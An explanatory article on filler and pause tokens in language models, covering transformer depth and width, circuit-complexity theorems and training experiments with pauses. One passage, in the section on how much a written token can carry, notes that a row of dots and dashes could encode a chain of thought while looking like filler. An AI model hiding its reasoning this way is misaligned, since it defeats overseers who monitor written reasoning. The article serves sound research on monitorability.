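# Filler and pause tokens in language models: extra computation without meaningful text

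## How a language model computes, and what a content-free step is

Filler tokens are words or symbols, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300, placed between a question and a language model's answer. They contain no information about the question, but some models answer certain kinds of questions more accurately when they are present. Researchers study this effect to learn how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down.

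A language model can answer the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" in several ways. It can answer directly, so that "80" is the first thing it writes. It can write out its working first (tungsten is 74, carbon is 6, the sum is 80), which researchers call a chain of thought. Or an experimenter can put fifty dots after the question and have the model answer where the dots end. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave 1,500 questions of this type to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models with public weights. Kimi K2 got 27.3% right when it answered directly and 35.6% right after a count from 1 to 50. DeepSeek V3 went from 21.1% to 24.1% with fifty dots. Neither the dots nor the count refers to tungsten or carbon, so the gains must come either from extra computation the model does as it processes the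 added symbols or from some side effect of those symbols.

### Tokens, positions and layers

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word, part of a word or symbol. DeepSeek V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. Each place in the sequence is called a position. The number of tokens can differ from the number of written symbols. In experiments by Brauer and colleagues, the number 5 in a count took two tokens, while a dot and its space together took one. Fifty dots and a count to fifty therefore add different numbers of positions, which matters when comparing results across filler types.

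Nearly all leading models use the transformer architecture. A transformer turns the token at each position into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a fixed number of layers. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have about 60 layers, and their vectors hold about 7,000 numbers each. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, a channel at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

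The update has two parts. A feed-forward part works on each position separately. The other part, attention, moves information between positions. Each position compares its own "query" vector with a "key" vector from every position it may read, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the "value" vectors held there. In the models at issue attention is causal, meaning that a position reads only itself and earlier positions. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the vector at position i after layer ℓ, and F for the layer's update, the scheme fits on one line:

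h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ−1) + F( h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

A vector at layer 20 therefore depends on the layer 19 vectors at its own position and earlier positions, but not on any vectors at later positions or in higher layers.

To produce the next token, the model converts the top-layer vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and samples one. That token joins the sequence and enters the bottom layer at the next position. Later text cannot change earlier vectors, so the software stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache, where later positions can read them. The model can therefore process all positions of a prompt in one pass, and then runs one more pass for each token it writes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides the computation for generation into the same two parts.

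Results can travel up through the layers and rightwards to later positions, but they can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A choice among 129,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the vector behind the choice, which holds some 7,000 numbers. Still, a token such as "74" gives the model's first layer a finished result to work on, which a dot does not.

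### Filler, pause tokens and text that carries content

A filler token is an ordinary token that is the same for every question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) built 17 kinds of filler this way in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, including counts, fixed lists of animal names, the digits of pi, and random numbers that stayed the same from one problem to the next. A filler token can therefore look meaningful, as "giraffe" does, but give no information about the problem.

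A pause token serves the same purpose but does not come from ordinary text. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) added one new token to the vocabulary, with a vector that the model learns in training, and appended ten or fifty copies of it to the question. They ignored the model's predictions at those positions until it had processed the last pause. The new vector added 1,024 adjustable numbers to a model with a billion, far too few to store useful knowledge about the tasks. Using a dedicated token keeps the delay separate from the full stop's ordinary use in written language.

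Papers use these terms differently. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) uses "pause tokens" for plain symbols such as "...", which are filler by the definition above. Theorists often use the term "padding" instead. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) describes padding, which appends blank tokens to the input, as a chain of thought in which every token is blank.

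All of these add content-free steps. A content-free step is an added position whose token carries no information about the question or the work done so far. This definition applies only to the token. The vectors the model computes at a dot's position can still depend heavily on the question, because attention gives that position access to everything to its left. A step is content-free whether or not the model computes anything useful there.

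Repeating the question is not a content-free step, although some researchers count it as filler. On the first reading, each word's position can use only the words up to that point, but in a second copy every position can use the whole question. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, include repetition in their broader definition of filler, and one of their tasks shows the difference. The model receives a list of numbers scrambled by a secret shift, which only the last token of the input identifies, so no number's position can undo the scrambling on the first reading. The filler in this task repeats the numbers after that token, so the position of each repeated number can use the shift. If the filler were dots, their positions would first have to retrieve the numbers through attention.

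Filler can be prefilled, meaning the experimenter places it in the prompt, or self-generated, meaning the model writes it. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023), for example, Kshitij Sachan asked models to produce "a b c d e" before solving a problem. Self-generated filler introduces a selection effect, because a model may not write the filler as instructed. Brauer and colleagues computed the accuracy of Kimi K2.5, a later model in the Kimi series, only on the 71% of attempts in which it complied. If it complied more often on easy problems, that accuracy would overstate the filler's benefit.

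Fifty dots lead to the same vectors whether the experimenter typed them or the model sampled them, because the vectors depend only on the tokens so far. Sampling the dots takes fifty passes, while prefilling them takes one. Each sampling pass feeds a token back to the bottom layer, but that token is always a dot, so it carries no information about what the model has worked out. The equivalence fails once the model can choose, for instance, when to stop or which symbol to write. Its choice can depend on its work so far, and a token that reflects that work is no longer content-free.

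### Serial depth and parallel width

Parallel width is the number of operations that can run at the same time, and serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Checking the sums on a hundred separate receipts needs width, and a hundred clerks can do it in the time one clerk needs for one receipt. Filling in a form where the result of each sum decides the next one needs depth, and extra clerks don't help because nobody can start line 40 before line 39 is done. The tungsten question needs a little of both, because a model can look up 74 and 6 at the same time but needs both numbers before it can add them.

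The length of a written chain of steps is a poor guide to its depth. Adding eight numbers as a running total takes seven additions in a row, but four people working at the same time can add them in pairs, then add the pair sums, then add the last two sums, in only three rounds. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) therefore defines depth as the fewest sequential steps needed to compute the same function with simple operations, and limits the total number of operations to rule out a giant table of answers. This is the time the work would take with one processor for every operation.

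Filler adds width to a model's computation. A model answering a question of K tokens has K vectors to work with at each layer, and M filler tokens raise that to K + M. Fifty one-token dots give DeepSeek V3 fifty more vectors at each of its 60 layers, or 3,000 in all. *Efficient Parallel Samplers for Recurrent-Depth Models* (2025) states more generally that copying each token several times multiplies the number of vectors a model computes in parallel without changing the number of serial passes.

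Adding filler tokens does not make the computation deeper. By the equation above, each step from one vector to another moves up one layer, so a path from the question to the answer can have no more steps than the model has layers, however many dots it passes through. *Turbo Connection* (2026) describes a link from the top layer at one position to the bottom layer at the next, which would let the longest path grow with every added token. Standard transformers have no such link, but they can write down intermediate results, each of which then goes through all the layers again. Pfau and colleagues call a computation instance-adaptive when what happens at a later token depends on the result found at an earlier one, and they hold that filler cannot support this kind of computation.

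### Two questions and three explanations

One of the two questions the experiments have to answer is whether filler adds width or depth in practice. The architecture limits what is possible, but it does not determine how a trained model uses fifty dots or whether extra width helps on a given task.

The other question is whether a gain from empty tokens shows that written reasoning does not steer the model. If dots raise accuracy, part of the benefit of a chain of thought might come from its length rather than its words, and the words might then only describe computation that happens elsewhere. The answer also affects the claim that language models have a global workspace (a limited store whose contents many processes can use at once), where that claim rests on written reasoning directing what the model does next.

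Three explanations of a gain are in play, and more than one can be true of the same experiment.

The simplest explanation is that filler adds width. The filler positions process the question, and the answer position reads their results from the key-value cache. If so, filler before the question should be useless because there is nothing to process yet, a prediction made in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Brauer and colleagues tested this and found no gain from filler placed there, on tasks where filler after the question did help.

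The architecture does not let filler tokens lengthen the longest possible chain of computation, but they may help the model complete more of it. A model that answers directly may not use all its layers, perhaps because it finds one of the atomic numbers too late for the remaining layers to add it. If the model finds that number at an earlier layer in a dot's position, more layers remain for the addition. Width and depth are hard to tell apart in such a case, because the extra parallel positions let the model use more of its existing depth.

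In the last explanation, the filler changes how the model processes the rest of the prompt, and the filler positions do no work on the question. A reader's comment on Sachan's post speculated that strange input prompts a model to look harder at the problem. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact version. Scores rose when the researchers placed long rows of slashes before the question, where causal attention prevents the slash positions from doing any work on it. Attention weights add up to one, so every slash takes a small share from the real words. The attention output for a real word becomes λ · (old output) + b, where λ is slightly below one and b is a nearly constant shift that the slashes contribute. This leaves fewer values close to zero in the first layer's feed-forward part. Shi and colleagues obtained similar improvements when they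 pushed such values away from zero directly, with no slashes in the prompt.

Their gains are modest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, three of the six models improved by less than half a point. The largest rise on the AIME 2024 competition, from 17.6% to 22.8%, equals between one and two of the thirty problems. Different models and tasks may explain the contrast with the null result of Brauer and colleagues.

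Baherwani and colleagues found better evidence for a changed reading when they blocked attention from the filler to all earlier text. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, was multiplying four-digit numbers with no worked examples in its prompt, and its gain from filler persisted, so the filler was not computing anything about the two numbers. The same group found that filler could also do harm in a similar way. With lists of animals or colours as filler, the larger Qwen3.5-397B dropped its short answer format, wrote at length, and fell from about 90% correct on multiplication to almost nothing. Because inserted tokens also shift positions and redistribute attention, Baherwani and colleagues do not attribute their gains to extra computation alone.

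## What proofs say about extra positions and extra serial steps

The number of layers limits how many serial steps a transformer can perform with filler tokens, and a similar count gives the number of further steps it can perform by writing out intermediate results. Theorists have also worked out which kinds of problem a transformer can solve with filler tokens, with written intermediate results, and with neither.

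### The step count

The equation in the previous section implies that each step on a route from the question to the answer moves up one layer, so a route in a model with L layers has at most L steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) also define a transformer as a stack of layers.

Suppose a 60-layer model finds the atomic number of tungsten at layer 10. A dot's position can pick up that number at layer 11, and the next dot's position can pick it up from there at layer 12. Each step to the right uses another layer, so the sequence ends at layer 60 however many dots the prompt contains.

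A written result changes the count, because whatever the model computes from a token such as "74" has all 60 layers ahead of it again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero. With T such tokens, the model makes T passes to write them and one more to answer, so the longest chain grows from L to L(T + 1). For 60 layers and 100 tokens, the maximum is:

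- with filler tokens, 60 steps
- with tokens that carry results, 60 × (100 + 1) = 6,060 steps

Both figures count each layer as one step. They would double if attention and the feed-forward part, which run one after the other within a layer, were counted separately. The larger figure also assumes that every token depends on the work done so far. Written reasoning contains many words that the model would have written whatever it had computed, such as "the" in "the sum is", and these add no more depth than dots do. If only ten of the hundred tokens depend on earlier work, the maximum is 60 × 11 = 660 steps.

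### How much a written token can carry

Written tokens add depth, but each one carries at most about 17 bits from the top of the model back to the bottom, because 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 131,072. A hundred written tokens can therefore carry at most about 1,700 bits, or about 1.5% of the 112,000 bits in a single vector of 7,000 numbers at 16 bits each.

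This limit applies only to passing results from late layers back to early ones. After the model writes "74", layer 30 at the next position can still use anything left in the key-value cache at layer 29 of the previous position. Layer 5 cannot use that material, so a late result can reach it only through the written token.

A single token can encode a small result. For example, five objects can be ordered in 120 ways, so specifying one order takes about 7 bits. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so it needs at least two tokens.

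The same arithmetic applies to filler that the model generates itself. A row of compulsory dots carries zero bits, so the maximum depth stays at 60 even though the model runs a hundred passes to write them. If the model can choose between a dot and a dash, each symbol can carry one bit, and the maximum rises to 6,060. A row of these symbols could encode a chain of thought while looking like filler.

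A model that writes only dots but chooses when to stop is an intermediate case. With a hundred possible stopping points, its choice carries less than 7 bits and adds almost no depth. The vectors after 40 dots are the same whether the model later stops at 50 or at 90, so a computer could process all hundred stopping points in parallel, find the first at which the model would have stopped, and use the answer from that point. This would take the usual 60 layers plus a quick selection at the end.

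Li and colleagues use a general form of this idea. A chain of ten yes-or-no tokens has only 1,024 possible versions, and a wide enough machine can try them all at once and keep the one that is consistent with itself. A chain of a hundred such tokens has about 10³⁰ versions, too many to try at once. Longer chains can add a great deal, but Li and colleagues prove that written steps add nothing to what a sufficiently wide transformer can do in one pass if their number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of steps.

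### Circuits as a yardstick

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to work out which problems need depth. A circuit takes a string of zeros and ones and passes it through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds to the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the time the work takes when every gate computes its output as soon as its inputs are ready.

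A circuit handles only one input length, so solving a problem takes a series of circuits, one for each length n. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs and the number of gates is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some power of n, such as n² or n³. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. TC0 is the larger class because majority is provably outside AC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results on both classes.

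Majority gates let a circuit count, which helps it compute parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. No AC0 circuit can do this for long strings, but London and Kanade describe a circuit with counting gates that needs only two layers. For a string of length n, the first layer has n gates, and the kth gate outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds these outputs with alternating signs, so three ones give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 (odd) and four ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 (even).

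Transformers suit this comparison because they also have a fixed depth and do much of the work in each layer in parallel. Attention takes averages over many positions, which is a kind of counting, so the matching class depends on how precisely the model stores its numbers. If the number of bits stays fixed while the input grows, the averages eventually become too coarse to count with, and the model can solve only problems in AC0. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the limit is TC0. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. About 17 bits are enough to number 130,000 positions, so 32-bit arithmetic behaves like the growing case at any realistic length, as London and Kanade note. But many companies now serve models at 8 or even 4 bits, which are too few to number that many positions.

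Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens does not let a transformer solve problems outside TC0. Pfau and colleagues explain that a transformer reading n tokens corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size. The extra tokens make the circuit larger, but its size remains polynomial and its depth does not change.

### Theorems on pause tokens and padding

That argument gives an upper limit, and London and Kanade proved that transformers with pause tokens can reach it. With polynomially many pause tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 at fixed precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. In both cases, the length of the model's vectors grows logarithmically with input length.

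The proof constructs a transformer that simulates the circuit. Each gate, and each wire between two gates, gets its own pause token. A token's positional encoding, the part of its vector that marks its place in the sequence, identifies which gate or wire it represents. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. In the first, each wire token copies the output of the gate where the wire begins. In the second, each gate token collects the values on its incoming wires and computes its own output. In this construction, adding pause tokens allows for more gates, but a deeper circuit requires more transformer layers.

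A transformer without pause tokens might already solve the same problems, so whether pause tokens add power is a separate question. London and Kanade proved a strict gain only for fixed precision. Without pause tokens, the transformer can be simulated by a circuit whose size is a particular power of n, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. This proof allows new weights to be chosen for every input length. If a single procedure must generate the weights for all lengths, the proof covers only models with a fixed number of layers and uses more than polynomially many pause tokens. At logarithmic precision, the setting closest to full-precision models, pause tokens are known to be enough for all of TC0, but there is no proof that a model without them falls short. Such a proof would have to show that a problem needs large TC0 circuits, which is notoriously hard, and the best known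 lower bounds are below the n² wires that attention alone uses.

London and Kanade also proved that adding pause tokens cannot fully make up for having fewer layers. For any fixed number of layers, a transformer with some larger fixed number of layers can solve problems that the shallower one cannot, even if the shallower one gets any polynomial number of pause tokens. The proof assumes fixed precision but no unproved conjectures. It relies on a result Johan Håstad published in 1986, that AC0 circuits with one more layer can compute functions that shallower ones of polynomial size cannot. The proof does not establish how many layers a given number of pause tokens could replace on a particular task.

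In a 2025 paper on padding, Merrill and Sabharwal reached the TC0 result by another route, with one set of weights for all input lengths. They assume logarithmic precision and a simplified attention, in which each position attends only to the best-matching positions and averages them if several tie. They also let each layer select part of a vector before rescaling it. Their proof translates a problem into a logical formula about positions in the text. For example, the statement "two positions hold the same word" has two variables, so a text of n words gives n² cases. One blank token handles each case, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula. A 20-word question would need 400 blanks for two variables and 8,000 for three.

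Another result in the same paper suggests a more everyday use for filler. In a causal model, only the computation at the last word of a question can use the whole question. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a causal transformer can make up for this with one blank token per word for each layer. Each block of blanks recomputes one layer for every word, using the full question. For a 20-word question and 60 layers, the construction takes 1,200 blanks.

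Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that these results depend surprisingly little on the simplified models used in the proofs. The equivalences hold for both the simplified attention and the softmax attention that real models use. They also hold for longer or shorter vectors, provided that each position has enough bits to record its own place in the sequence. Precision still determines whether the equivalence is to AC0 or TC0. Depth also still matters, because a padded transformer can go beyond TC0 only by running its layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs.

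### Theorems on chain of thought

Written steps can take a transformer beyond TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer can simulate one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with each token it writes. A transformer that writes t tokens can therefore do anything a Turing machine does in t steps. The proof of this assumes logarithmic precision, the same simplified attention, positions that attend only to earlier positions and not to themselves, and a small change to how layers rescale their vectors. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate t written steps on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² time. This result doesn't need the special assumptions.

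The gain depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length, n. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete reasoning problem that becomes solvable with a logarithmic number of steps. With about n steps, the transformer can follow any process that has a fixed number of possible states and reads its input once from left to right. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

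Li and colleagues obtained a similar result for fixed precision. Each written token gives the output of one gate in a circuit. To write a token, the model uses attention to fetch the gate's inputs from the question or earlier tokens, then computes the output. T tokens can therefore simulate a circuit with T gates, even if the gates form a single chain of depth T. As in the pause-token construction, the positional encoding specifies how the gates are connected, and the weights may differ for each input length.

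*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that once the budget of written steps is at least n, increasing it slightly always makes new problems solvable. For example, a transformer can solve some problems with about n^1.01 steps that it cannot solve with about n. Filler does not scale this way, because a transformer with any polynomial amount of it stays inside TC0.

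In the table of results, n is the input length. Without extra tokens, vector length grows with the logarithm of n.

| Extra tokens | Fixed precision | Logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | Less than AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | Exactly AC0 | Exactly TC0 |
| About log n written steps | Within AC0 | Within TC0 |
| Polynomially many written steps | Every problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve | Exactly P |

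With fixed precision, written steps provably let a model solve problems that filler doesn't, such as parity. A model with only filler stays in AC0, so it can't compute parity for long strings. A model that writes after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even can solve it for n digits with n tokens. With logarithmic precision, the advantage of written steps depends on whether TC0 is smaller than P, which Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as an open question in August 2026.

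### Three numbers that sum to zero

The three-number task of Pfau and colleagues illustrates the theorems with a problem that suits filler. Each number is a short row of digits, and the model has to say whether the list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every column. The numbers 27, 41 and 42 qualify, because 2 + 4 + 4 and 7 + 1 + 2 both equal 10. A list of 12 numbers contains 12 × 11 × 10 / 6 = 220 possible triples. Checking one triple requires no result from any other, so all 220 checks could run at the same time.

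A transformer can use fewer dots than there are triples, because attention can search a whole list in one step. Twelve numbers form 66 pairs, and each pair gets a dot. In one layer, each dot's position attends to its two numbers and adds them. In the next layer, it searches the list for a third number that would complete the sum. The answer position then checks whether any dot has found one. A list of 100 numbers has 161,700 triples but would need only 4,950 dots, and the number of serial steps from question to answer would be the same as for twelve numbers.

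Whether a model without dots must fail is less clear. One attention layer compares positions in pairs, so as lists get longer, the number of triples should outgrow what a fixed number of layers can check. Pfau and colleagues offer this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem. They cite an earlier estimate that a transformer with ten million parameters could in principle solve lists of up to 10,000 numbers directly. They consider that figure unrealistic because their larger model failed on much shorter lists when trained to answer at once. No theorem predicts its failure at 12 numbers, so that failure is evidence about what models learn.

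### Composing permutations

Other problems seem to need depth. Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and we have a list of instructions for rearranging them. Swapping the first two gives BACDE. Moving the last cup to the front then gives EBACD, and reversing the row gives DCABE. Each rearrangement is a permutation, and the obvious way to find the final order is to apply them one at a time, since each acts on the result of the one before. A model that writes out the new order after every instruction can handle a list of any length that fits in its context, and each order takes 7 of the 17 bits available in a token.

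Li and colleagues use another circuit class, NC1, to show that filler cannot replace this writing. NC1 contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of n. It includes every problem in TC0. David Barrington proved in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, the permutation problem therefore lies outside TC0. In that case, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it for lists of every length, even with polynomially many dots, but it can by writing about n steps.

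The "if" matters because the separation of TC0 from NC1 is a conjecture. It was still unproved in August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether TC0 is smaller than P as open, and a proof of the conjecture would have settled that too, because NC1 lies inside P. Since then, it has become less safe to assume that conjectures in this field will stay open. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes two AI-written proofs from November 2026 that settled famous questions about the minimum work a computation needs. One separated the algebraic classes VP and VNP, and the other determined the exact exponent for matrix multiplication. Neither decides the permutation question, because both concern the number of additions and multiplications in algebraic computations, not circuits of majority gates.

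Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five positions. With a chain of thought, the models solved the task well. Part of that advantage could come from training, because a written solution gives the model many more correct values to learn from. The researchers therefore trained a third group to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, without feeding them back in as tokens. These models did better than those trained on the answer alone but much worse than those using a chain of thought, especially when they had few layers. This supports the claim that feeding results back matters in itself, but the models were shallow, so the comparison cannot show what 60 layers could do.

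### Combining steps in pairs

Sixty layers could compose a long list of permutations, because much of the work can be done in parallel. Swapping the first two of five cups and then moving the last one to the front amounts to a single permutation, which a model can work out without knowing the cups' current order. Eight instructions therefore take three rounds rather than eight, like the sum of eight numbers in the previous section. Combining neighbours in pairs leaves four permutations, then two, then one that has the effect of the whole list.

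Each doubling of the list adds one round, so 100 instructions take seven rounds and 1,000 take ten. London and Kanade cite a more general theorem by Liu and colleagues, which shows that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can follow any process with a fixed number of states. Even if a round took five layers, a 60-layer model could run 12 rounds, enough for 4,096 instructions. The conjectured impossibility concerns lists that grow without limit, which eventually need more layers than any fixed number, so it gives no reason to expect a large model to fail on a list of 100.

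Combining steps in pairs works when the model can merge two steps before their input is available, and when the merged step is not much larger than a single one. Running totals and shuffles meet both conditions. A chain of look-ups, such as finding the birthplace of a book's author, meets them only with extra computation. The second look-up depends on the author, but if the model has narrowed the author to ten candidates, ten positions can look up their birthplaces at the same time, and the model can later discard nine. Filler tokens could provide those positions. The computation grows with the number of candidates, so the method soon becomes impractical when almost anything could be the intermediate result.

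The method seems not to work at all on some chains. Li and colleagues give the example of repeated squaring, where each step squares the previous result and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Merging two squarings gives a fourth power, which still takes two multiplications in a row to compute, so merging saves no time. Li and colleagues classify this task as inherently serial under standard cryptographic assumptions, although the version they trained models on does not meet the exact conditions of those assumptions.

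If dots improve a model's accuracy on the sum of eight atomic numbers, the model may have looked up all eight at once and added them in pairs. That fits easily within its existing layers, so the gain need not come from extra serial depth. To infer that filler had added depth, a researcher would need a task with no such shortcut and a chain of steps longer than the number of layers. Because dots add no serial steps, no model could solve that task reliably with dots alone.

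### Growing questions and finite models

AC0, TC0 and P describe how resources must grow as inputs get longer. A deployed model has a fixed size and a maximum input length, and any finite set of questions can be answered by a circuit of some fixed depth, even if that circuit is just an enormous lookup table. We therefore can't use these classes to determine whether a particular model will answer a particular 50-word question. The step count does apply to a single model at a single input length, but it limits only the length of the chain of serial steps, not how much the model can compute within 60 steps.

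The positive theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Their constructions assign every blank token a role, such as representing one wire of a circuit or one case of a formula. Ordinary training does not assign these roles, and neither does putting a row of dots in a prompt. London and Kanade say their work offers no theory of whether models can learn to use the extra power. In their training runs on parity, as in the experiments of Pfau and colleagues, models learned to use filler only when the training data included intermediate results that the model could compute in parallel.

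The proofs may also require unrealistic amounts of filler. "Polynomially many" can mean n³ tokens, which is a million for a 100-token question, and London and Kanade expect that some tasks would need orders of magnitude more pause tokens than input tokens. Experiments on large models typically add between ten and a few hundred, and the theorems don't show whether that few would help. They also don't show how many layers a trained 60-layer model uses in sequence when it answers directly, and therefore how much depth is left for filler to use.

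## Experiments that train models with filler or pause tokens

Researchers have trained models on data containing pause tokens or dots to test whether the models can learn to use the extra positions. They have used both ordinary language tasks and puzzles designed so that extra positions should help.

### Pauses in pretraining and finetuning

Goyal and colleagues introduced the pause token in 2023 and used it in both pretraining and finetuning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in general text. This text has no marked point where a question ends and an answer begins, so they inserted pauses at random, at a tenth of the 2,048 positions in each sequence. In finetuning, the shorter stage that adapts a model to one task, they put all the pauses between the question and the answer.

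Training normally penalises a model for each token it fails to predict. Goyal and colleagues dropped the penalty wherever the next token was a pause, because they wanted the pauses only to delay the answer and saw no use in teaching the model to produce them. The model can still learn to compute something useful at the pauses, because when it gets a later word wrong, the correction runs back through every vector that fed into the prediction, including those at the pauses.

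The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Pauses counted towards that total, so the pause models trained on 10% less real text than the standard ones. The table shows the larger model's scores, in percent, with pauses in neither stage, one stage or both. Where finetuning included pauses, the score is the better of the results with ten and fifty pauses.

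| Task | No pauses | Finetuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
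| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Everyday physics (PhysicalIQA) | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Choosing the next sentence (HellaSwag) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. With pauses only in finetuning, the gains were mostly small, and two scores fell. Goyal and colleagues suggest that standard pretraining biases a model towards quick computation, and that a short finetuning stage does not undo this bias. The model in the pretraining-only column was pretrained with pauses but answered without them, and it gained little on most tasks, so most of the benefit did not come from better general representations.

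The researchers repeated each finetuning run five times but did not repeat the pretraining, so the spread they report does not include variation between pretraining runs. The one-point gain in school mathematics is about as large as that spread. The smaller model improved on six tasks but not on SQuAD, where the larger one gained almost 20 points. The best number of pauses varied by task. SQuAD scores were higher with fifty pauses than with ten, while in mathematics fifty pauses removed nearly all of the gain.

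Goyal and colleagues also tried putting the pauses before the question. The SQuAD score was 44.0, well below the 55.9 with pauses after the question but above the standard model's 36.4. This is a weaker test of width than it would be in a fully causal model, because their finetuned models could attend to the question in both directions. A pause at the start could therefore still process the words after it.

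### Gains that come from training itself

Pauses might also help by changing what a model learns, even if it computes nothing useful at them when it answers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for such an effect in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*. In ordinary finetuning on worked solutions, the model uses its vector at the full stop ending one step to predict the first word of the next, and training on that prediction changes the vector. If a pause follows the full stop and training ignores the prediction of the pause, the vector at the full stop is no longer trained for an immediate prediction and can hold information that is useful later.

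They found signs of this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model that they finetuned on synthetic arithmetic problems. After training with pauses, a simple classifier that read only the vector at the full stop identified the result of the current step 28% of the time, compared with 13% after ordinary finetuning. Pauses also reduced forgetting. Kim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one family of number sequences and then on another. Its final prediction error on the first family was about a quarter as high when the second round included pauses, and it learned the second family equally well either way.

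Their reinforcement learning experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The models wrote all their solutions without pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when computing the update to the weights. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose by 1.3 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 0.4 points for one with 4 billion. Extra positions at answer time cannot explain these gains, because the models answered without pauses. But the gains are small, and no similar effect accounts for the 20 points on SQuAD, which the model of Goyal and colleagues gained only with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning.

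Goyal and colleagues trained a model with pauses in both stages of training, then removed them at test time, and its accuracy fell sharply. But a model that has always answered after ten pauses may fail without them because the prompt looks unfamiliar, so the drop does not prove that the model was computing anything at the pauses.

### Where to put the pauses

If pauses help by changing training, their placement should matter even when their number stays the same. Kim and colleagues compared four ways of placing pauses in the worked solutions used to finetune a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table shows average scores in percent.

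| Placement of pauses | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Between question and solution | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random in the solution | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before words the model found unlikely | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| At the ends of steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |

Only pauses at the ends of steps clearly helped in both subjects. In mathematics, pauses between question and solution did slightly worse than no pauses, which fits the weak results that Goyal and colleagues got from finetuning alone with the same arrangement. The mathematics average is fragile because it gives equal weight to five tests, one of which has only 40 problems. The model with pauses at the ends of steps solved four more of those 40 problems than the ordinarily finetuned model, which accounts for 2.0 points of its 2.5-point lead. The same placement raised the mathematics average in all six models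 tested, by 1.7 to 6.3 points, which is better evidence that it helps.

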